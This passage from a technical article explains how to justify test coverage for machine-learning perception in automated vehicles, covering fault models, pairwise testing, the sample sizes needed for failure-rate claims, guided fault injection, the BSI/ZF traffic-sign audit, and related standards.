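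The five grids have 252 rows in total. They combine factors only within a group, so no row contains both a scratched lens and low light. Combining all the groups would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 81 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work.

Some details of the method also need work. The factor "malicious attacks" can only be true or false, so a single row would have to represent every sticker, projector and laser attack. The method leaves out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause lost frames, because these don't change the image. A developer would have to cover transmission faults separately. The rules for impossible combinations are unclear too. Shahbeigi and colleagues link scratches to obstructions, yet one of the rows they print has a scratch and no obstruction.

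Situation coverage is useful because it shows gaps in testing. However, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) noted that earlier studies had hardly examined whether it finds more failures than other ways of choosing tests, and the 2025 position paper adds no measurements.

### Twenty tests for 180 combinations

Even a small grid of five fault types, four strengths, three lighting conditions and three weather conditions has 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations to test. Pairwise testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors occurs in at least one test. Each test can contain only one of the 20 pairs of fault type and strength, so the tester still needs at least 20 tests.

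Twenty are also enough in this case. In the following plan, each cell is one test.

| Fault | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | Day, dry | Dusk, fog | Night, rain | Day, dry |
| Scratch | Dusk, rain | Night, dry | Day, fog | Dusk, rain |
| Noise | Night, fog | Day, rain | Dusk, dry | Night, fog |
| Blur | Day, dry | Dusk, fog | Night, rain | Day, dry |
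| Tilted camera | Dusk, rain | Night, dry | Day, fog | Dusk, rain |

The tests cover every fault and every fault strength in each kind of light and each kind of weather, as well as all nine combinations of light and weather. *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a report by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), describes pairwise testing as a common starting point. The method is based on the observation that many software defects depend on the interaction of a few parameters.

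However, the plan can miss a failure that requires three particular values. It tests the heaviest mud only on a dry day. If the model detects signs behind heavy mud by day and light mud at night, but misses them behind heavy mud at night, all 20 tests can pass. The plan covers 67, or a third, of the 201 combinations of three values in the full grid. Covering them all takes at least 60 tests. If a failure requires one particular combination of all four values, the plan has a 20 in 180 chance of including it, or 11%.

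One run per combination is too few for a learned model. Suppose the model misses 10% of the signs behind medium mud on rainy nights. A single test of this combination will pass nine times out of ten. Tests on twenty different recordings would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of including at least one miss.

The share of failed tests in such a plan isn't the failure rate in real use. ETSI points out that combinatorial tests cover the conditions evenly, while some conditions are more common than others in reality, so testers have to weight the results. In the plan above, two of the 20 tests, or 10%, take place in fog at night. If such conditions make up 0.5% of driving, each of these two results should have a weight of 0.5 / 10, or 0.05.

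### Sample size when no run fails

For statistical evidence, the tester draws runs at random from the conditions of use and counts the failures. Suppose that the true failure rate is p. A single run then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough runs to make such a clean result unlikely if the rate were really p or higher:

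(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If one of the 299 runs fails, the tester can't add a few more until the result looks acceptable. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim about 1%. If the developer changes the model after a failure, the count starts again with new runs.

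The confidence level describes the test method. If the true failure rate were 1%, a series of 299 runs would be free of failures only about 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the developer knew before the test.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but successive camera images are not. If m images come from the same approach to a sign and their results have a correlation of r, then n images are worth only about

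n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. Suppose that a tester has 6,000 images from 30 approaches, with 200 images each, and r is 0.9. They count as about 33 images, far fewer than the 299 the tester needs. This is another reason to count whole approaches, which should involve different signs, places and days.

The runs must also come from the conditions of use, which rules out a series with mud on the lens in every run. The 20 pairwise tests don't meet this requirement either, because the tester chose them to cover combinations.

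An attacker can break both assumptions by finding one sticker pattern that works and using it on every sign. Even if none of 299 random patterns works, the failure rate on the attacked signs may approach 100%. Developers should therefore report how thoroughly the testers searched for attacks and with what budget.

Even for accidental faults, it is hard to know how often each condition occurs. ETSI describes approaches that assign probabilities to conditions in the environment, such as rain at night, and then sample tests according to those probabilities. This is more realistic than weighting all conditions equally, but the resulting failure rate is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities.

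### Random and guided choice of faults

Random selection wastes many runs when dangerous faults are rare. An influential attempt to choose them more efficiently is Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested two driving systems, one from Nvidia and an early version of Baidu's Apollo, and defined a safety margin:

safety margin = distance free of obstacles − stopping distance

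A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, another car cut in at motorway speed and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash.

Jha and colleagues defined 41 faults, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. A driving scenario had 2,400 frames, which gave 98,400 combinations of fault and frame. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days, so they instead trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving system influence one another. For each frame of a fault-free run, the network predicted how each fault would change the car's movement and therefore its safety margin.

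The method selected 561 faults from three scenarios with Apollo in less than four hours. Jha and colleagues simulated them, and 460 (82%) led to a hazard, mostly a collision with a pedestrian. These 460 faults belonged to only 68 of 7,200 frames, for example those in which the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake.

The paper's speed-up of 3,690 times compares the 615 days with only the four hours of selection. Simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours. With that time included, the speed-up is still about 250 times.

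Several weeks of random injection, 5,000 experiments in all, produced no hazard, but these experiments evidently used milder faults than the guided ones, so the two results can't be compared directly. The random experiments included 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor running Nvidia's system, while the guided ones set outputs in Apollo to extreme or wrong values. The three scenarios contain 295,200 combinations of fault and frame, of which at least 460, or 0.16%, are hazardous. If the 5,000 random experiments had drawn from this list, about eight should have led to a hazard, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.04%. On the same list, the guided method would have found up to about 500 times as many hazards per simulation as random selection.

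Guided selection reduces coverage. The Bayesian network never selected 56% of the fault types. These may be harmless, but Jha and colleagues simulated only the faults the network selected. Their results therefore show how often the network raised a false alarm (101 of 561 faults), but not how many dangerous faults it missed.

Later studies confirm the advantage of guided selection. Zhao and colleagues found it for bit flips in openpilot, although their random runs flipped only sign bits. *InjectV* (2026) compares guided and random selection more fairly, with equal numbers of injections and the same mix of register and memory faults in both groups. Guided selection found 48 security violations and random selection found 2. The target was authentication software on a simulated processor, so the factor of 24 may not apply to a learned model.

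A tester can use guided selection and still estimate a failure rate by recording how likely the method was to choose each fault:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ (uᵢ / sᵢ) · zᵢ

Here uᵢ is the probability of the fault in run i under the conditions of use, sᵢ is the probability that the method selects it, and zᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. If a fault occurs in 0.1% of drives but the method selects it in 20% of runs, each failure with this fault counts as only 0.005 of a failure. The estimate works only if the method has some chance of selecting every fault that can occur in use. A method that never tries 56% of the fault types doesn't meet this condition, so the tester has to mix in some random runs.

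### General standards for testing AI

Current standards describe these methods but don't specify how much testing is enough. ETSI states that it is "still unclear" how developers could provide evidence of test completeness, especially for deep neural networks. Its report also discusses *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which casts further doubt on simple neuron coverage. ETSI adds that this study didn't examine more complex measures, such as a version of MC/DC for neural networks or measures that divide up the possible inputs, so its findings may not apply to them.

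ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) applies the general software testing standards of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI. Developers first identify the risks of their system, then select tests for its data, its model and the complete system. The specification covers common coverage measures and AI-specific ones in separate subclauses, and an annex gives an example risk assessment. Other parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series cover verification and validation, red teaming (testing by people who act as attackers), and generative language systems. The series applies to AI in general, so a carmaker still has to relate the tests to automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) and to the hazards of driving.

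ETSI also recommends matching the testing effort to the risk. For the 180 combinations, a developer might run the 20 pairwise tests first, then test heavy mud at night in every kind of weather, because missing a stop sign would be especially dangerous in those conditions. ETSI warns that changes to the training data or parameters can invalidate existing tests. After retraining, the developer can reuse the grid and the fault model but has to check whether they still fit the retrained model.

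## Justifying coverage for a particular use case

A coverage rationale is the documented argument that the chosen tests suffice for one use case. The developer explains why the fault model includes some faults and excludes others, and why the test results are good enough. Both explanations depend on what the AI model does in the vehicle.

### Why one list can't fit every function

If a camera delivers no images for half a second, a speed-limit display updates slightly late, which hardly matters. If the same fault delays emergency braking at 50 km/h, the car travels about seven metres further before it starts to brake. The fault therefore justifies a long series of tests for emergency braking, but perhaps only a single test for the speed-limit display.

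Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten driving functions before choosing one for a trial audit. The table gives their ratings for five of them.

| Function | Safety relevance | Attacks on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | High | Simple |
| Map-based localisation | High | Complex |
| Behaviour prediction | High | Unrealistic |
| Driver monitoring | Medium | Unrealistic |
| Traffic sign assistant | Low | Simple |

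Based on these ratings, a developer of driver monitoring would do little testing against attacks and more with sunglasses, low sun and types of faces missing from the training data. The ratings only compare the ten functions with each other, and they can become outdated. They date from 2023, two years before the *SLAMSpoof* experiments used lasers to shift a vehicle's calculated position by more than a lane's width.

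Exposure depends on where a system is used and who operates it. Heavy rain is an everyday condition for a car in Germany. A shuttle that stays in its depot during heavy rain does not need to be tested driving in such weather, but its developer has to test whether it actually stays in the depot.

Backup systems also change what the model has to achieve. If a developer splits a safety requirement between redundant elements, those elements have to be independent, and *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites work that verifies this while the system is running. Such a check matters when a car gets speed limits from both a camera and a map, because the two sources may contain the same mistakes if the map's publisher collected the limits with a similar recognition model.

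A universal pass mark fails for the same reasons. A 90% success rate may be acceptable for a display that the driver can ignore, but an emergency brake with that rate would miss one obstacle in ten. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) similarly argues that safety arguments built with AMLAS, a method for machine learning, have meaning only within the wider system and its operating conditions.

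### The rationale step by step

For an invented lane-keeping function, the developer could build the rationale like this:

1. The developer describes the intended function and its operational design domain. The car steers along its lane on motorways at 60 to 130 km/h, by day and night, but not on snow. The driver keeps watching the road.
2. The developer lists hazards and threats. The car could drift into the next lane, and the TARA adds the threat that someone paints false lane markings.
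3. The developer selects dirt on the camera, low sun, lost frames, a misaligned camera and false markings, with a reason for each. A separate list contains the excluded faults. Snow is on it because the function has to switch off there, so the developer adds a test of whether it does.
4. The developer sets the strengths. For dirt, they examine cameras from used cars, test up to the dirtiest one found and then go one step further.
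5. The developer calculates the number of tests from the failure rate they have to rule out.
6. The developer fixes the acceptance criterion, for example no unflagged lane departure in any run.
7. The developer writes down the remaining risk, such as dirt and low sun occurring together, and names the person who accepts it.

Engineers often find candidate faults with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through a process step by step and ask what could go wrong, why, and with what effect. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), by the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies this method to machine learning. For attacks, the developer can also consider how concrete the research is. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels, from theoretical work without a specific application to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. A low level can justify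 postponing a test, but the developer should reassess the level regularly.

Exclusions need the closest scrutiny because they take the developer no effort. If snow is excluded because the function switches off in snow, a test can check that claim. If low sun is excluded only because the developer cannot simulate it, the fault should stay in the fault model as an untested cell, and the gap belongs under remaining risk.

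### From accepted harm to a threshold

The developer should base the acceptance criterion on how much harm they are prepared to accept. An example in ISO 21448 uses a number of collisions per distance driven. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how developers can break such a criterion down into criteria for intermediate events. If these events are much more common than collisions, the developer can test their criteria with less driving.

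For one fault, a simple version is

s_max = A / (λ · u)

Here A is the accepted number of dangerous events per million kilometres, λ is the number of times the car encounters the fault over that distance, and u is the share of silent failures that neither the driver nor a backup corrects. The result, s_max, is the highest acceptable silent-failure rate.

Suppose that the developer of the lane-keeping function accepts 0.01 dangerous lane departures per million kilometres because of a dirty camera. The car encounters this fault 50 times over that distance, and drivers fail to correct 2% of the silent failures. The function may then fail silently in at most 0.01 / (50 × 0.02), or 1%, of these encounters. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 299 test runs without a silent failure.

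Each number on the right-hand side needs its own evidence. The accepted harm must also be summed across faults, because ten faults with 0.01 each already use up 0.1. Multiplying the numbers can also mislead. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that overlooked dependencies can invalidate such a breakdown. For example, drivers may correct fewer errors on wet nights, when dirt also degrades the image most. If they miss 10% of errors instead of 2%, the permissible rate falls to 0.2% and the test needs 1,497 runs.

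### The BSI and ZF requirements

BSI and ZF developed a catalogue for this kind of argument in the AIMobilityAuditPrep project, which took twelve months according to B2B Cyber Security. It contains 50 generic requirements or best practices, some for the entire system and others for the AI subsystem. They cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. The project left out fairness and privacy.

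Some of the requirements come from ISO 26262. Von Twickel lists the test methods the project drew on for entire systems: fault injection, error guessing, tests derived from field experience, stress tests, and tests for robustness and resistance to interference. For the AI subsystem, the list includes requirements-based tests and back-to-back comparisons between a model and its code. The project adapted some of the standard's recommendations to networks; for example, a recommendation to compare the design model with the finished system became a requirement to explain the network's decisions.

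Alagarswamy and colleagues describe three audit steps for each requirement:

1. The auditor selects the parameters for the use case, if necessary with domain experts, and records the rationale for them.
2. The auditor describes the procedure, which can be a measurement, a review of documents or both.
3. The auditor assesses the results and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

The first step is the most important one for Requirement 7, which requires performance to comply with the "allowed worst-case error". Alagarswamy and colleagues rate the effort of making this requirement specific as major. Nobody can test it until someone chooses a measure of performance, a worst case and a limit.

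The trial used a traffic sign assistant, mainly because it was simple to build and test. In such a system, a detector finds the sign in the camera image and a classifier identifies it. The audit covered only the classifier, a ResNet-18 (a common image-recognition network with 18 layers). It was trained on the German traffic sign benchmark, which has 43 classes, with no altered images added. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was above 99%.

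| Requirement | Parameters | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: worst-case error | Over 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.72%) | Fail |
| 7: worst-case error | Over 90% accuracy under PGD, budget 0.3 | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.40%) | Fail |
| 30: independent datasets | None | Three datasets without shared images | Pass |
| 33: explained decisions | Decision depends on the sign's figure, colour or shape | Centre of the image matters most | Pass |

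Both passes rest on limited evidence. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against splitting one video recording across several datasets, but the only evidence they cite is that the sets are disjoint and follow the same distribution. Datasets with no image in common can still contain different photographs of the same physical sign. For Requirement 33, they used a method that highlights the image regions that most influence the decision. Since the images are already cropped to the sign, a highlighted centre shows that the network responds to the sign, but is weak evidence of whether it uses the figure or only the colour.

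### The reasons behind 90%

Alagarswamy and colleagues give two reasons for the rain test: heavy rain is common in Germany, and an accuracy of 90% still makes the assistant reliable enough. The first is a good reason to include rain in the fault model, but it doesn't support the threshold, because a common fault calls for a stricter limit than a rare one. The second is only an assertion that 90% is enough. Alagarswamy and colleagues present both parameters as examples and say that a real use case needs a rationale from domain experts.

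The example also mixes two uses of the classifier. The researchers assume that the assistant can't take control of the car, and they justify the 90% for an assistance system. But they select the requirements from those highly recommended at ASIL A, the level they expect if the signs help to regulate the car's speed. The mismatch didn't affect the three requirements in the trial, which have the same rating at every ASIL, but it could matter for others in the catalogue.

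Rain and attack also share the same threshold, although the developer can weight only the rain result by how often the condition occurs.

### What the rain result covers

With n images and a measured accuracy p, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.7872 and n = 2,580, this gives 78.7% ± 1.6 percentage points, or 77.1% to 80.3%. The failure is therefore not due to chance in the choice of images. A measured accuracy of 90.5% would meet the criterion as written, but its interval would include values below 90%. The classifier would need about 91.2% to keep the whole interval above the threshold. The rationale should state whether the threshold applies to the measured accuracy or to the whole interval.

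The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were drawn, and it assumes that the images are independent. If the set contained five images of each physical sign, and results for images of the same sign had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,580 images would provide only as much information as 860 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to 2.7 percentage points.

It also doesn't cover the realism of the simulated rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts have to judge whether the strength of the rain and the structure of the drops are representative. If the simulation draws streaks of the same pixel length on every cropped image, they hide more of a small, distant sign than of a large one. In real rain, the detector may also miss the sign, and then the classifier receives no cropped image.

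The mix of signs is another open question. The total of 2,580 images equals 60 × 43, which suggests that there were 60 images of each type of sign. On the road, some signs are far more common than others, and confusing two speed limits is worse than confusing two warning signs. The result also applies only to this one trained model.

### A budget without a unit

The PGD result is harder to interpret because Alagarswamy and colleagues give the budget as 0.3 without naming the norm used to measure the size of a change. If 0.3 is the limit for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can shift every value by up to about 76 of 255 levels. That limit is almost ten times the common budget of 8/255, and changes that large would be easily visible.

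The 0.3 could also be a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. In an image with 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, the typical change per value would then be 0.3/√3,072, or about 1.4 levels, which nobody would notice. An accuracy of 21% would be alarming in that case, though unsurprising under the first reading.

The number of search steps is also missing. A thorough search with the large per-pixel budget usually leaves an undefended network with almost no correct answers, so the remaining 21% may mean the search was short. To make the test repeatable, the rationale has to include the norm, pixel value scale, step size, and number of steps and restarts. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that attacks in the physical environment are a greater threat than digital ones and more important to test.

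### Informing the driver or setting the speed

The same ResNet-18 needs separate coverage justifications for a car that only displays the speed limit and a car that adjusts its speed to it. In this invented example, a dangerous event means driving well above the limit because of a misread sign. Both developers accept one such event per million kilometres driven in heavy rain, and both cars pass 20,000 speed-limit signs over that distance.

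| | Display only | Speed control |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard | The driver trusts a wrong limit | The car speeds up or brakes wrongly |
| Likely risk class | QM | ASIL A or higher |
| Silent failures that nobody corrects | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Highest permissible silent-failure rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| Approaches without a failure, at 95% confidence | 59 | 5,990 |
| Safe reaction to an unreadable sign | Show no limit | Keep a safe speed and alert the driver |

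The permissible rates differ by a factor of 100 only because of u, the share of errors that nobody corrects. The classifier, the rain and the accepted harm are the same. The developer of the display would have to support the figure of 1 in 1,000 with a study of drivers, because drivers who trust the display may stop looking at the signs.

The classifier that BSI and ZF tested would probably fail in both cars. Its error rate in simulated rain was 21.3% per image, but both criteria apply to a whole approach. If the car uses the majority result from five images and the errors are independent, it fails to get a correct majority in 6.8% of approaches, which is still above 5%. Real errors in the same rain are hardly independent.

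For speed control, even a perfect result on the 2,580 images wouldn't be enough. The benchmark contains eight speed limits with 60 images each, so only 480 images are relevant. With no errors in 480 independent images, the developer could rule out only error rates of 0.62% or more, which is far above 0.05%.

The fault models also differ. The display needs tests with rain, dirt, low sun and damaged signs. Speed control needs the same tests, plus tests with late outputs, an outdated map and a sign that applies only to the exit lane. If a motorway limit of 120 is misread as 20, a driver who sees the absurd value on a display ignores it, but a car that obeys it may brake hard in front of a lorry. The developer of the speed control therefore needs a separate criterion for limits misread as far too low.

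An attacker needs the same effort to deceive either car, but can do more harm by deceiving the one that acts on the sign, so the threat has a higher impact rating in that car's TARA. A sensible criterion for speed control applies to the whole car: no attack within the stated budget may make it exceed the map's limit by more than 10 km/h or brake harder than a set value. The tester then attacks the camera, first while the car has a correct map and again while the map lacks the limit. For the display, it may be enough to measure how often the attack works and to warn drivers about the limits of the function.

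A display rated QM can still be hazardous, because the rating doesn't cover hazards under ISO 21448, such as signs misread in the rain. Speed control can also require more than ASIL A. BSI describes level 2 automation, where the driver still has to watch the road, and level 4, where nobody has to intervene. Without a driver, the share of uncorrected errors rises, so the developer has to recalculate the threshold.

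### CARIAD's link between ASIL and test methods

None of this determines how rigorous the test methods have to be. In CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), employees Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke propose adding three phases to the development process: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase has to deliver results with defined properties, such as robustness, interpretability and the ability to deal with uncertainty.

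Developers check these properties with test methods for machine learning. Each method has a "rigor" value, an idea from IEC 61508, that reflects how effectively it achieves the desired property. The more effective the methods, the higher the ASIL that the model can achieve. According to CARIAD, development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept, and one team used it to find gaps in its choice of training data. The company is describing its own work and provides no measurements.

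CARIAD's proposal fills a gap, because ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't define how an AI system achieves a particular ASIL. But the proposal addresses only the methods. A function's hazards determine the ASIL it needs, and suitable methods alone don't meet that ASIL's requirements. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German work on designing automated vehicles, explains that the ASIL also limits how often certain random failures may occur.

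The developer has to use a test method that suits the ASIL and obtain a result that meets the acceptance criterion. A more rigorous method does not make up for a poor result. If the 78.72% had come from a test track with real rain, the evidence would be better, but the classifier would be just as bad. Rigour is also hard to measure for data faults. The developer could assess how effective a simulated rain test is by applying it to several models with known weaknesses in real rain and counting how many of those weaknesses it exposes.

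### BSI's process guideline and the A5 draft

AIMobilityAudit, the follow-up to BSI's project with ZF, was to examine more complex systems and lead to a technical guideline for vehicle approval. Von Twickel described it in 2023 as under way. In January 2025, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) reached GRVA, the UNECE working party on automated and connected vehicles, as document GRVA-21-28. BSI's related document GRVA-21-27 (2025) calls the *Process Guidelines* a technical guideline. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists both documents on the agenda under "Artificial Intelligence in vehicles".

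The second, broader direction is BSI's AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5). BSI published a draft in July 2026 for comment until 31 August. According to *A5* (2026) by the German security consultancy usd, the first criteria form a basic module that doesn't depend on any technology or application. The audit method follows BSI's C5 catalogue for cloud services and the international auditing standard ISAE 3000.

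| | Field | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| CARIAD's proposal | Machine learning in driving functions | Rigour of test methods for each ASIL |
| BSI's process guideline | AI security in vehicles | Deriving requirements and evaluating them in practice |
| A5 draft | AI systems in general | Common criteria and an audit method |

A carmaker could combine the three by deriving its security requirements with a process such as BSI's, choosing methods to match the ASIL, and having an auditor examine the organisation's general controls under A5. However, general criteria for AI systems can't contain a rain threshold for traffic signs, so the carmaker still has to justify that figure.

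BSI's older *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* likewise states that an audit report doesn't by itself imply that a service is robust enough for a given application. Users have to assess that risk themselves.

### A rationale that fits tests already passed

A developer could run many tests, keep the ones the model passed and then write reasons for choosing them. The reasoning in the BSI and ZF example is loose enough to allow this. The classifier would have passed the rain test with a threshold of 75%, and "sufficient reliability" could have justified that threshold just as well.

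Trying several versions of a test has the same effect. Suppose an unsuitable model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a rain test. If a developer tries ten versions, with different drops and strengths, and the results are independent, the model has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least one.

Fixing the criteria in advance prevents this. Before the first run, the developer deposits the fault model, the number of runs and the thresholds with someone outside the project, and afterwards reports every run, including aborted ones. Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing* documents a process that helps with the records. It requires a defined test approach, with links in both directions between the approach and both the requirements and the results. These links make it easier to spot a threshold that isn't based on a requirement. They are easy to break, however.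 In von Twickel's slides, the requirement for independent datasets is numbered 30 in one place and 14 in another.

A developer may have a good reason to change a plan, for example if the rain simulator turns out to be faulty. The developer should then record the reason, keep the old results and repeat the test on new images.

Criteria fixed in advance can still be too lenient, and a developer who expects problems with low sun can exclude that condition from the start. An independent assessor therefore has to challenge the list of exclusions and choose some of the tests. If the model fails in 5% of the cells in the complete fault model and the assessor draws 30 cells at random, the chance of finding at least one failing cell is 79%. This works only if the draw includes cells that the developer excluded and the developer doesn't know the selection beforehand. BSI's catalogue for cloud services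 lists the auditors' qualifications and independence among the conditions for a useful report.

The developer can check some assumptions only once the system is in use. If the rationale for speed control is based on 2% of the signs appearing in heavy rain, but the cars record 6%, the permissible silent-failure rate drops from 0.05% to about 0.017%. Silent failures don't show up in the cars' fault logs, so the developer has to find them in other ways, such as by looking at cases where drivers override the set speed or by having people check a sample of recorded approaches by hand. If the predicted rate is 0.05%, reviewers should find about 5 failures in 10,000 recorded approaches in heavy rain. If they find 15, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because chance alone would produce 15 or more only about 0.02% of the time.

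Regulators and standards bodies are moving towards such checks. PRISSMA, a French research project on AI in autonomous transport, calls for rules on the in-use data that manufacturers must report to the authorities. *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the ETSI specification TS 104 008, under which software compares logs, test results and data samples with preset requirements, either on a schedule or after an event such as a model update or a change in the incoming data. The provider can review the results internally or give external auditors access.

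Field data arrive only after people have started using the car, so the manufacturer can't use them to justify a weak rationale at release. They also reveal little about attacks that nobody has yet tried. Retraining the classifier in response to poor field results can also affect the vehicle's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, UNECE's vehicle regulation forum recommended in June 2024 that software updates shouldn't significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. After retraining, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests on the new classifier and use the field data to correct the assumed frequencies, strengths and driver reactions.
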